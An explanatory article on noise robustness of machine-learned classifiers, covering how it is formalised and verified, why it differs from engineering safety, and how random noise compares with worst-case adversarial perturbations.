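# Robustness to Input Noise as a Safety Property of Machine-Learned Classifiers

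## What are a classifier, input noise and a safety property?

Robustness to input noise means that a small disturbance of the input does not change the class that a classifier outputs. A system that recognises stop signs in camera pictures should still recognise one when the picture is slightly grainy. Classifiers learned from data often fail this requirement, sometimes on changes that no person can see. Developers want to use them in cars and aircraft, where a wrong class can hurt someone. The requirement can be written as a formula, unlike "recognise stop signs correctly", so a computer program can try to prove or refute it for a given classifier.

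Researchers in this field commonly call noise robustness a safety property, which can be misread as meaning that a robust classifier is safe. In *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) presented a method for checking this property in a widely used family of classifiers, but warned that satisfying it is generally not enough to ensure safety.

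### From input to class

A classifier is a learned function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The input is a vector, a list of numbers called features, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image or the distances and speeds that a radar measures. The classifier computes one score per class, then usually converts the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1, like probabilities. The common choice for this conversion is softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. The classifier picks the class with the largest number. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a small example in which outputs of 0.8 and 0.2 mean class 1, and outputs of 0.3 and 0.7 mean class 2.

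A neural network computes a score for each class by passing the features through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. A tree ensemble computes its scores by adding up or averaging the outputs of many decision trees, each of which sorts the input through a series of yes-or-no tests such as "is the speed below 0.4?". Both then pick the class with the highest score.

Suppose a classifier warns of collisions between two vehicles. It has two features, the distance *d* between the vehicles and the speed *v* at which they approach each other, both scaled from 0 to 1. Its score for "clear" is *d* and its score for "collision" is *v*. At *d* = 0.60 and *v* = 0.48, softmax gives 0.53 for "clear" and 0.47 for "collision", so the classifier reports "clear". The two scores are equal wherever *d* = *v*. On a graph, these points form a diagonal line called the decision boundary, and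 the reported class changes when an input crosses it.

Real decision boundaries have more complicated shapes. Trees that test one feature at a time cut the space of inputs into boxes, so the boundary of a tree ensemble runs in steps parallel to the axes. Many neural networks use a unit called ReLU, which lets positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. The boundaries of these networks consist of flat pieces joined at many angles. With hundreds of features, nobody can draw the boundary, and an input with a high score may lie much closer to it than the score suggests.

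### Noise and how to measure it

Input noise is any disturbance added to the input that should not change the right answer. Much of it is physical. Sensor electronics add random fluctuations to each reading. In low light, a camera collects so little light per pixel that an evenly painted wall comes out speckled. Image compression discards fine detail, and even a working distance sensor has a measurement error. For images, *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) also considers scratches, bad camera angles, lighting and weather. The term covers deliberate disturbances too, including those an attacker picks to do the most damage.

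Researchers commonly use two measures of size to judge whether a disturbance is small. The vector δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ) represents the disturbance, and each entry is the change to one feature.

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one feature: max |δᵢ|.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length: √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).

In the collision example, the smallest disturbance that moves the input (0.60, 0.48) to the boundary lowers the distance by 0.06 and raises the speed by 0.06, so that both equal 0.54. This disturbance has an L∞ size of 0.06 and an L2 size of about 0.085. If only the distance sensor errs, it has to be off by 0.12 to reach the boundary. Suppose a specification sets the robustness margin ε, the largest disturbance the classifier must withstand, at 0.07. The classifier fails at this input if the margin is measured in L∞ but passes if it is measured in L2, so a margin is hard to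 interpret unless its norm is also given.

The two measures can differ more as the number of features grows. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with grey levels from 0 to 255. Shifting every pixel by one grey level gives an L∞ size of 1 and an L2 size of √784 = 28. Shifting a single pixel by 28 levels gives a size of 28 in both measures. An L∞ margin surrounds the input with a box, and an L2 margin surrounds it with a ball. In 784 dimensions, the corners of the box are 28 times as far from the centre as its faces are.

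Neither norm depends on what the picture shows. A small norm is a proxy for "should not change the right answer", and somebody has to judge whether it is a good one. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that a human observer would give every point in a region around an input the same class. The user of the method chooses the region.

### Testing and verification

Testing means running the classifier on a selection of inputs and checking its answers. A passed test shows that the classifier is correct only for the inputs tested, which are always a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani give the number of noisy variants of one image of a digit, with a margin of one grey level, as 2⁷⁸⁴, which has 237 digits.

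A verifier is a program that takes a trained model and a stated property and tries either to prove that the property holds for all the inputs it covers or to find an input that violates it. The property usually consists of a precondition, which picks out a set of inputs, and a postcondition, which the output for each of those inputs must satisfy. An input that meets the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition is a counterexample. Albarghouthi illustrates this with the function *x* + 1, the precondition *x* ≤ 0.1 and the postcondition that the result be at most 1. Setting *x* to 0.1 gives 1.1, so 0.1 is a counterexample and the property is false.

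Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the model once, but a proof covers inputs that nobody will ever run, so its reliability depends on the verifier. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or refutes it.

Many useful verifiers are sound but not complete, which means they never prove a false property but can fail to prove a true one. For example, suppose a verifier has to prove that *x* − *x* stays below 0.5 for every *x* between 0 and 1. The property is true because the expression always equals 0. To reduce computation, however, the verifier works out the range of each term separately. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between −1 and 0, so the sum must lie between −1 and 1. This range is correct but too wide to prove the property, because the calculation ignores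 the fact that both terms contain the same *x*. The method is still sound because the range it produces always contains the real values.

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella built one of the earliest verifiers for neural networks on this principle in 2010. The 2016 post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* on decomposition.al explains that their method replaces the network with a simpler, coarser one. If the coarse network satisfies the property, so does the real one. Otherwise, the method tests the offending input on the real network. If the real network behaves correctly on that input, the counterexample is spurious, and the method refines the coarse network a little and starts again.

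Guidance from the University of York on neural networks in safety-critical applications calls for both extensive testing and verification. Testing finds many failures quickly and with little effort, while a sound verifier can prove that none exist within a stated neighbourhood of an input.

### Two meanings of "safety"

In the theory of programs, "safety" is a technical term. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties to be proved about a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. In his worked example, a producer process puts messages into a buffer with room for *b* messages, and a consumer process takes them out. The safety property is that the producer never puts a message into a full buffer and the consumer never takes one from an empty buffer.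 Lamport proves this by showing that the number of messages in the buffer, *n*, satisfies 0 ≤ *n* ≤ *b* throughout the run. A requirement that each waiting message eventually reach the consumer would be a liveness property.

In a later comment on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport recalls that he took the word "safety" from Petri nets, a graphical model of concurrent processes, so the choice had nothing to do with accidents. He took "liveness" from there too, and both words have similar but formally very different meanings in Petri nets.

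Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the idea exact. They treat an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property *P* as the set of executions that have it. *P* is a safety property if every execution σ outside *P* has some finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an *i* such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P

Here σᵢ stands for the first *i* states of σ, and β for any continuation of them. The bad thing happens at an identifiable point, and nothing that follows can undo it. With a liveness property, every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) describes automata that read an execution state by state. If the execution violates a safety property, the automaton for that property gets stuck after finitely many steps. A finite record of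 an execution can therefore show that it violates a safety property, but not that it violates a liveness property, because the required event may still happen.

Noise robustness fits this definition well. These classifiers carry nothing over from one input to the next, so an execution consists of reading an input and reporting a class. The bad thing is a change of class caused by noise within the margin, and a single noisy input that produces it permanently refutes the requirement. One run can expose a violation if the requirement concerns a single reference input whose class is already known. If the requirement covers every possible input, showing a violation takes a pair of runs, one with the noise and one without, and specialists call this a "2-safety" property.

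Engineers use "safety" differently, to mean freedom from unacceptable risk of harm when the whole system operates in its environment. Safety in this sense comes in degrees, depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, and is a property of the whole car or aircraft.

A program can satisfy a safety property in the formal sense without making anyone safer, and it can be dangerous without violating one. "This program never prints the letter q" is a safety property, but it has no bearing on whether anyone gets hurt. An automatic brake that never engages is dangerous, though it may break no rule about what the software must not do. The requirement that the brake engage becomes a safety property if it includes a deadline, such as 0.2 seconds after a detection, because the failure is final once the deadline passes. Formal methods do not supply that deadline, so it has to come from somebody who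 has thought about stopping distances and pedestrians. Albarghouthi describes safety as a program never reaching a bad state and adds that "bad" depends on the task. His examples are a factory robot that exceeds its speed limit near workers and an aircraft that turns towards an intruder. He lists robustness separately.

### How the two meanings became mixed

The engineers' meaning came first in this field. Kurd and Kelly, who proposed safety criteria for neural networks in 2003, were concerned with arguing that a system is acceptably safe. Pulina and Tacchella then called a network safe if its output always stays within stated bounds. Their case study was a network with three hidden units, trained on 141 examples, that predicts the position of the end of a robot arm from the angles of its six joints. The two meanings are almost the same here, because the bounds marked a region in which the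 arm could move safely. But the network only predicted the arm's position, so the arm could still leave that region even if every prediction stayed within bounds.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani credit a 2012 paper by Pulina and Tacchella with naming this requirement on outputs "global safety". The 2016 post on decomposition.al described it as a little dull, since a programmer can clip any out-of-range output. The post also raised the harder problem of what "safe" could mean when the output is a class, as in deciding whether there is a pedestrian in the crosswalk.

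Huang and colleagues observed that a self-driving car's controller may act on a label from an image classifier, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit", and concluded that the safety of the decision reduces to the correct behaviour of the learned component. Nobody can formally specify what a stop sign looks like, however, so they replaced correctness with a condition that can be checked. They call a network "safe" for an input and a surrounding region if it assigns every point in the region the same class as the input. Safety in this sense describes how the network labels one image and its surrounding region, rather than how the car behaves. decomposition.al's *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”* (2016) welcomed the paper but called the restriction to a particular input a pretty big limitation. The definition also counts a network as safe for an image of a stop sign if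 it labels every point in the region, including the image itself, as a speed limit.

Others looked for more neutral terms. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018), a survey that Pulina and Tacchella co-wrote, places the 2010 requirement under "global invariance" and the work of Huang and colleagues under its local counterpart. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani renamed "global safety" as "plausibility of range", explaining in a footnote that they wanted to avoid confusion with safety as a term in dependability engineering. The old name would have been especially misleading for classifiers, where the property requires only that the probabilities lie between 0 and 1. A classifier can satisfy it while misclassifying every input. Their paper still defines this property and noise robustness in a section titled "Safety Properties", using "safety" in the formal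 sense.

The verdicts "safe" and "unsafe" remain in use. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) starts from a set of acceptable output classes and proposes intermediate verdicts for a network whose only outputs outside that set are tolerable mistakes. These verdicts take some account of how bad a mistake is, as engineers do. But the verifier cannot determine which mistakes are tolerable, because that depends on how the rest of the system uses the label.

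## What exactly does a noise-robustness requirement say?

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani state noise robustness as "Property 1" of their paper. For a function f and a robustness margin ε, it reads:

∀x ∈ Xⁿ, ∀δ ∈ Δⁿ: f(x) = f(x + δ), where Δ = {d : −ε < d < ε}

The symbol ∀ means "for every". Xⁿ is the domain of f, the set of all n-feature inputs it accepts. Δ contains every number strictly between −ε and ε, and the noise vector δ has one such number for each feature. The noise can change all the features at once and independently, so the noisy inputs x + δ fill the L∞ box around x. The formula contains no probabilities, so a single counterexample refutes it.

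In the paper, f returns a score for each class, and a separate function f_c picks the class with the highest score. Read literally, Property 1 forbids any change in the scores, so a shift from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.2) would violate it even though the class stays the same. For a classifier, the useful requirement replaces f with f_c.

The requirement also depends on the form of the noise. Pulina and Tacchella's similar "stability" property uses a single number as noise instead of a vector. If that number shifts every feature equally, it cannot change the class in the collision example, because the class there depends only on the difference between distance and speed.

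Property 1 also doesn't specify what happens when noise pushes an input outside the domain, for example when a distance of 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1 rises by 0.05. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by counting a noisy input as a failure only if it belongs to a set of admissible inputs, is close enough to the original and changes the output in a specified way.

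### Why no useful classifier satisfies it everywhere

Suppose the domain is a box, and the classifier puts input a in one class and input b in another. Let D be the largest difference between a and b in any one feature. Choose a whole number N larger than D/ε and walk from a to b in N equal steps:

xₖ = a + (k/N)(b − a), for k = 0, 1, …, N

Every point of the walk lies in the domain. Each step changes each feature by at most D/N, which is less than ε, so each step is a permitted noise vector. If Property 1 held, x₀ and x₁ would have the same class, x₁ and x₂ would too, and so on along the walk, so a and b would have the same class, which they do not. At least one step therefore changes the class and violates the property. The same argument works in any connected domain, meaning one that is not split into separate pieces, because a chain of short steps joins any two of its points.

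A classifier with one feature between 0 and 1 might report "low" below 0.5 and "high" from 0.5 upwards. With ε = 0.1, a walk from 0 in steps of 0.09 reaches 0.45 and then 0.54, where the label changes. Every input strictly between 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε violates the property, even if 0.5 is exactly the right threshold. A smaller ε narrows this strip but never removes it, and if retraining moves the threshold, the strip moves too.

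Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani acknowledge in their description of VoTE, their verification tool, that a classifier always has violating points on either side of a boundary. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues note in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) that only "degenerate" networks, which give every input the same label, can satisfy the plain requirement.

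Discrete features are an exception, because the walk needs intermediate points. If a feature counts an aircraft's running engines, ε is 0.5, and noisy inputs must stay in the domain, no permitted noise can change the count. A classifier that uses only this count therefore satisfies Property 1 trivially.

Grey levels are also discrete, but they avoid this problem only if the margin is smaller than one level. If a change of one level counts as noise, a series of permitted changes can turn an image of a 3 into an image of an 8. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) handles mixed data by letting each numerical feature differ by at most a whole number ε and requiring the categorical features to be identical.

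### Local robustness at chosen inputs

The most common repair is to choose an input x₀ in advance and check only the box around it:

∀δ ∈ Δⁿ: f_c(x₀ + δ) = f_c(x₀)

This is local robustness. Property 1 is global robustness, which demands the same at every input in the domain.

A local requirement covers only the regions around the chosen inputs, which can be a small part of the domain. In their collision-detection study, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani checked boxes with ε = 0.05 around 3,000 test inputs with six features. Each feature has a range at least 1 wide, so the boxes together fill at most 3,000 × 0.1⁶ of the domain, or 0.3%. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, object that no principle guides the choice of inputs and that developers typically choose them ad hoc.

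In return, local robustness is much easier to verify. The class at x₀ is known, so the verifier only has to look for one input in the box with a different class. In the global form both inputs can vary, so showing a violation requires comparing the classes of two inputs. This makes global robustness a 2-safety property, which is a type of hyperproperty (a requirement on combinations of runs).

Verifiers usually deal with this by self-composition. They place two copies of the network side by side, treat them as one network with twice as many inputs, and look for a pair of nearby inputs that get different classes. This takes a lot of computation. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) report in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that tools for local robustness handle thousands of neurons, while earlier global verifiers managed tens at most. Their tool proved a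 repaired form of global robustness for a network with 500 ReLU units.

Another global requirement does not use labels. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) require that a chosen output change by no more than a stated amount whenever two inputs differ by at most ε in every feature. A ReLU network on a bounded domain can satisfy this if that amount is large enough, because its outputs change continuously. The requirement suits controllers such as adaptive cruise control, whose commands should not jump, but it suits tree ensembles less well because their scores jump wherever an input crosses from one box to the next.

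### Excluding a strip around the boundary

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani say that their property applies only to points farther than ε from any classification boundary. If dist(x, B) is the L∞ distance from x to the decision boundary B, the requirement becomes:

∀x ∈ Xⁿ with dist(x, B) > ε, ∀δ ∈ Δⁿ: f_c(x + δ) = f_c(x)

Every classifier, however bad, satisfies this version, because noise smaller than an input's distance to the boundary cannot push the input across it. The informative quantity is the share of the domain that the strip takes up. In the small collision example, where the class changes at *d* = *v*, a margin of 0.07 excludes every input whose distance and speed differ by 0.14 or less, which is 26% of all possible inputs.

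The requirement can rule out some classifiers if engineers choose the excluded region before they look at the classifier. Suppose that in the threshold problem they exclude everything strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 and set ε to 0.1. A classifier with its threshold at 0.5 passes, while one with its threshold at 0.45 fails at the input 0.4. However, this approach requires knowing where the ambiguous inputs lie, which nobody can write down for images.

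The region also has a minimum width. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that two locally robust inputs with different labels must lie more than 2ε apart. Otherwise the point halfway between them would be within ε of both and need both labels.

### Robustness only where the model is confident

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues keep the global form but apply it only to confident answers. They define confidence, conf(x), as the largest of the softmax values and require, for a threshold κ:

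∀x, x′: (|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every feature i) and conf(x) > κ ⇒ f_c(x) = f_c(x′)

Each feature can have its own margin εᵢ. At a decision boundary the two leading classes tie, so neither can have confidence above 0.5, and any confidence threshold κ of 0.5 or more exempts the boundary from the requirement.

This was tested on small networks with up to 50 neurons. For a network that sorts loan applicants into good and bad credit risks, verification found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved the property above 0.75, even for large input differences. The proof guarantees that the network's answers are consistent, not that they are correct, and its accuracy was only 71%.

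The drawback is that the requirement doesn't cover inputs classified with confidence below κ, and the right κ depends on the classifier. In the collision example, noise of up to 0.07 in each feature can change the difference between the two scores by up to 0.14. A difference of 0.14 corresponds to a confidence of 0.535, so the classifier satisfies the requirement at κ = 0.535. Multiplying both scores by 10 leaves every label unchanged but raises the necessary threshold to about 0.80. With the original scores, the confidence never exceeds 0.73, so the classifier satisfies the requirement at κ = 0.75 only because the requirement covers no inputs. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) computes the threshold as the smallest class confidence at which the property holds.

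In their 2026 paper, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues argue that the 2024 definition is often too strict, because it counts a change of label as a violation even if the new label has low confidence. Their symmetric version applies only when both inputs have a confidence above κ. Their example is a classifier with one feature *x* and the scores *x* and 0, which is more than 75% confident only if *x* is more than about 1.1 from zero. With κ = 75% and ε = 1.5, noise can turn 1.1 into −0.4, which changes the label and violates the 2024 definition. The new confidence is only 60%, so the change doesn't violate the symmetric version. The classifier satisfies the symmetric version for all inputs, because two confident inputs with different labels are at least about 2.2 apart, which is more than ε.

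The symmetric version is reasonable if the system passes doubtful cases to a person. If the system acts on every label, the change this version permits may be the harmful one. The symmetric version is also weaker, which can make it easier to prove. On a network for avoiding aircraft collisions, with ε = 0.001 and κ = 0.6, one verification tool proved the symmetric version in just under two hours but timed out on the other version.

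### Letting the classifier abstain

Leino and colleagues add an extra class, ⊥, which means that the classifier declines to answer. Writing F for the classifier with this extra class, they require:

∀x₁, x₂: ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ F(x₁) = ⊥ or F(x₂) = ⊥ or F(x₁) = F(x₂)

A classifier can satisfy this if it abstains in a strip between the classes. To decide when to abstain, their network uses a bound Kᵢ on how much the score of class i can change per unit of change in the input. If class j has the highest score yⱼ, the score for ⊥ is the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε among the other classes i. The term (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε is the most that noise of size ε could raise yᵢ relative to yⱼ under these bounds. The network abstains if the score for ⊥ is higher than yⱼ.

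In the collision example, both bounds are 1 in the L∞ norm. At (0.60, 0.48) with ε = 0.07, the score for ⊥ is 0.48 + 0.14 = 0.62, which exceeds 0.60, so the classifier abstains. With ε = 0.05, the score is 0.58, so the classifier reports "clear". Running this check with ε/2 is enough to keep regions with different labels ε apart, because each side of the boundary contributes half of the gap.

The idea also applies to classifiers other than neural networks. *Beyond Robustness* (2021), a paper on tree-based classifiers, points out that any classifier becomes globally robust in this sense if it gives its usual answer only in a region where it is known to be stable and returns ⊥ everywhere else.

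A classifier that always abstains also satisfies the requirement, so a robustness result of this kind means little without the share of inputs that the classifier answers. *Playing it Safe* (2019) describes a trade-off in which a wider strip catches more of the inputs an attacker has altered but also makes the classifier decline more ordinary inputs, which count as errors. A brake controller also needs a rule for what to do when the classifier returns ⊥.

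The guarantee also depends on the program that calculates the bounds. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed that earlier programs could certify answers that were not robust. Some of these programs relied on an approximation method that does not guarantee a true upper bound. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and proved its code correct.

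### Tolerating rare failures

Mangal and colleagues consider the worst-case requirements too strong for settings without an attacker, where some noisy inputs hardly ever occur. They draw two inputs from a probability distribution D that represents real use. With p for the tolerated probability of failure, their requirement is:

Pr(‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖ given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − p

The outputs for two close inputs must therefore differ by at most k times the distance between the inputs, in all but a fraction p of cases. This limits how much the scores can change but does not require the labels to match. For example, the collision classifier, whose scores are *d* and *v*, meets the requirement with k = 1 for every pair of inputs, but its label still changes at the boundary.

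For labels, the corresponding requirement at one input is:

Pr(f_c(x₀ + δ) = f_c(x₀)) ≥ 1 − p, with δ drawn from a stated noise distribution

The classifier with its threshold at 0.5 changes its label for the input 0.45 if the noise is 0.05 or more. If the noise is spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, this happens 25% of the time. If the inputs are also spread evenly from 0 to 1, the label changes in only 5% of cases. The classifier cannot satisfy Property 1, but it can meet a probabilistic requirement with p = 0.05 over its whole domain.

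Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, connect worst-case and probabilistic requirements. They give each output a safety level, which is negative when the output is unacceptable, and ask what level the network reaches with probability at least 1 − p. At p = 0, this is the worst-case level.

The drawback is that somebody has to supply the distribution and justify the tolerated rate. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, criticise the tolerance as an extra parameter that makes results harder to interpret. A guarantee for evenly spread noise also may not hold for other kinds of noise.

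### Same label or correct label

All the label-based requirements so far compare the classifier's labels only with each other, so a classifier that labels every input "low" satisfies them. To include correctness, let c(x) be the right class of x. This gives three possible requirements at a chosen input, and a classifier can meet one while failing another. The table applies them to the threshold problem with ε = 0.1, where the right class changes at 0.5.

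| What the noisy input must receive | Formula, for every δ ∈ Δⁿ | Threshold at 0.5, input 0.45 | Always "low", input 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label reported at the centre | f_c(x₀ + δ) = f_c(x₀) | Fails | Passes |
| The correct label of the centre | f_c(x₀ + δ) = c(x₀) | Fails | Fails |
| Its own correct label | f_c(x₀ + δ) = c(x₀ + δ) | Passes | Fails |

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) calls the version that requires the centre's correct label throughout the ball "constant in the ball" and the version that requires each point's own correct label "exact in the ball". It favours the exact version because a perfect classifier can fail the constant one, as the threshold at 0.5 does in the table. The exact version is harder to check in practice, since a test set supplies the correct label of each test input but not of every point around it.

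The right version depends on what the disturbance does. If a faulty sensor turns a true value of 0.45 into a reading of 0.52, the right answer is still "low", so the centre's label is the proper standard. If the value itself has risen to 0.52, the right answer is now "high". *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) notes that comparing predictions with each other and comparing them with the truth are equivalent if the classifier labels the original input correctly and the disturbance does not change the true class.

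Published work does not always distinguish the versions. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for probabilistic robustness, gives a formula for the probability that a noisy input receives its true label, but describes it as the probability that the prediction stays unchanged. If a classifier gives an image the same wrong label under all noise, the formula gives 0, but the probability described is 1. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani likewise define robustness by equal outputs, then report the percentage of test samples with "no misclassifications" in the box.

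### Plausibility of range

The companion property in Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's paper is plausibility of range, their new name for "global safety". With f(x) = (y₁, …, yₘ) and limits αᵢ and βᵢ for each output, it reads:

∀x ∈ Xⁿ, ∀i ∈ {1, …, m}: αᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ βᵢ

For probabilities, every αᵢ is 0 and every βᵢ is 1. A single run can violate this property, and decision boundaries don't prevent a classifier from satisfying it on its whole domain.

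A correct softmax guarantees these limits, and so does averaging probabilities in a random forest. The check is therefore mostly useful for finding programming errors. For example, if a program divided each exponential by the sum of the scores instead of the sum of their exponentials, two classes with a score of 1 would each get a "probability" of 1.36.

### Half-width or full width

The same margin, such as ε = 0.05, can describe boxes of different sizes. In Property 1, each feature can move by almost ε in either direction, so ε is half the width of the box. But Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani write that VoTE checks a hypercube "with sides ε" centred on the test point. Taken literally, this lets each feature move by only ε/2 in either direction. Elsewhere in the paper, they add training noise drawn from the range −ε to ε, which matches Property 1.

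The difference can change whether a classifier satisfies the property. With a threshold at 0.5, ε = 0.05 and a test input of 0.46, the box in Property 1 runs from 0.41 to 0.51 and contains a change of label, while the box with sides ε runs from 0.435 to 0.485 and contains only one label. With six features, the larger box has 2⁶ = 64 times the volume of the smaller one.

The requirement also depends on whether the noise can equal its limits, especially when features are whole numbers. In the digit study, the margin is one grey level. The strict inequalities of Property 1 would then allow no change, since 0 is the only whole number strictly between −1 and 1. If the limits are included, most pixels can take three values, which gives up to 3⁷⁸⁴ images. The paper's figure of 2⁷⁸⁴ is based on two values per pixel, which fits neither reading. Two robustness percentages can therefore be compared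 only if both reports state the half-width of the box, whether its edges are included, and the units of each feature.

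## How does random noise differ from worst-case noise?

A classifier fails a worst-case requirement if even one noise vector causes an error, but random noise may hardly ever produce that vector. The gap between random and worst-case noise can grow with the number of features, and it is easy to calculate when the decision boundary is flat.

### A flat boundary

Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of w·x + b, where w contains one weight per feature. Its decision boundary is flat. Let d be the L2 distance from an input to that boundary. Gaussian noise adds an independent random error to each of the n features, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change the label. If u is the vector of length 1 in that direction, this part is:

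u·δ = u₁δ₁ + … + uₙδₙ

A weighted sum of independent Gaussian errors is also Gaussian. Its variance is σ²(u₁² + … + uₙ²), which equals σ² because u has length 1. The label flips when u·δ exceeds d, so:

Pr(flip) = Φ(−d/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The number of features, n, does not appear in the result, but it affects the length of the noise vector. The squared length is a sum of n terms that average σ² each, so the length is about σ√n.

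In the collision example, the input (0.60, 0.48) lies 0.085 from the boundary. Noise with σ = 0.05 flips its label with probability Φ(−1.7), or 4.5%. A typical noise vector has length 0.05 × √2 = 0.07, close to the 0.085 of the shortest disturbance that flips the label.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so n = 150,528 and √n is about 388. If random noise flips the label 1% of the time, then d, the length of the shortest disturbance that flips the label, is 2.33σ. The noise vector is about 388σ long, or about 167 times d. Suppose σ is 10 grey levels and all values have weights of equal size. Changing about 6% of the values by one grey level each, in the right directions, is enough to flip the label. Random noise changes most values by several levels, yet leaves the label unchanged 99% of the time.

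The gap also depends on the norm and on the direction of the boundary. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) studies noise spread evenly over an L∞ box. Up to a constant factor, the box can be ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times as wide as the worst-case margin before noise flips the label with a given small probability, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖w‖₂ is their Euclidean length. This ratio is √n if all weights are equally large, but only 1 if a single feature decides the class. Tree ensembles resemble the second case, because their boundary near an input often depends on only one feature. The large gap found in image networks may therefore be much smaller for tree ensembles.

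### Curved boundaries

For a linear classifier with n input dimensions, an input must move about √n times as far in a random direction as in the worst-case direction before its label changes. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Frossard and Fawzi, 2015) derived this factor. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended it to classifiers whose decision boundaries curve only gently.

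The theorem's condition for "flat enough" uses the largest ball that touches the boundary at each point from one side without crossing it. For a purely random direction, the smallest of these balls must have a radius at least 5n times the input's distance to the boundary, which is more than 750,000 times that distance for the 224 × 224 image. The radius is hard to estimate with so many features, so the researchers looked at two-dimensional slices instead. The boundaries in these slices were nearly flat, except where the boundaries of several classes met.

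In "semi-random" noise, an attacker chooses the worst disturbance within a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions. If the input has n dimensions, the attacker needs a disturbance about √(n/m) times as long as the shortest unrestricted one that changes the classification. An attacker confined to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a disturbance only 10 times as long. In tests on four image networks, with 1,000 images each, the average measured distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one for subspaces from a quarter to a hundredth of the full dimension. Even a heavily restricted disturbance can be too faint to see and still change a network's answer. In one demonstration, the only permitted disturbances were combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" spread over a photograph, and an invisibly faint combination made the network report "pineapple".

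### From error rates to the nearest error

The flat-boundary formula also works in reverse. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, the nearest error should lie at the distance

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images, and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each test image, they found the σ at which a network mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most increases the network's error.

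Most images lay close to the predicted line, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on noisy images. The largest deviation came from a network with adversarial training (training on disturbances chosen to cause errors), whose nearest errors were farther away than predicted. Ford and colleagues concluded that worst-case errors are no closer than the error rate under random noise would suggest, so explaining them does not require a strangely shaped boundary.

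The prediction applies to one wrong class at a time. With noise of σ = 0.08, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is 0.246 away, and the attack found one 0.189 away. But an attack that could target any wrong class found an error only 0.024 away.

A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for a boundary of any shape, but it concerns the noisy copies rather than the original image. If the error rate μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary keeps the noisy copies as far from errors as possible. With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, although in CIFAR-10 they are typically 5.5 from the original image. The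 five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to this limit, so moving errors much farther from the noisy copies would require a lower error rate under noise. Even at σ = 0.6, a distance of 5 requires an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, discusses a similar result for points on a high-dimensional sphere. It presents the result as a warning about geometry, not a proof that robustness on real images is impossible, since real images may be arranged quite differently.

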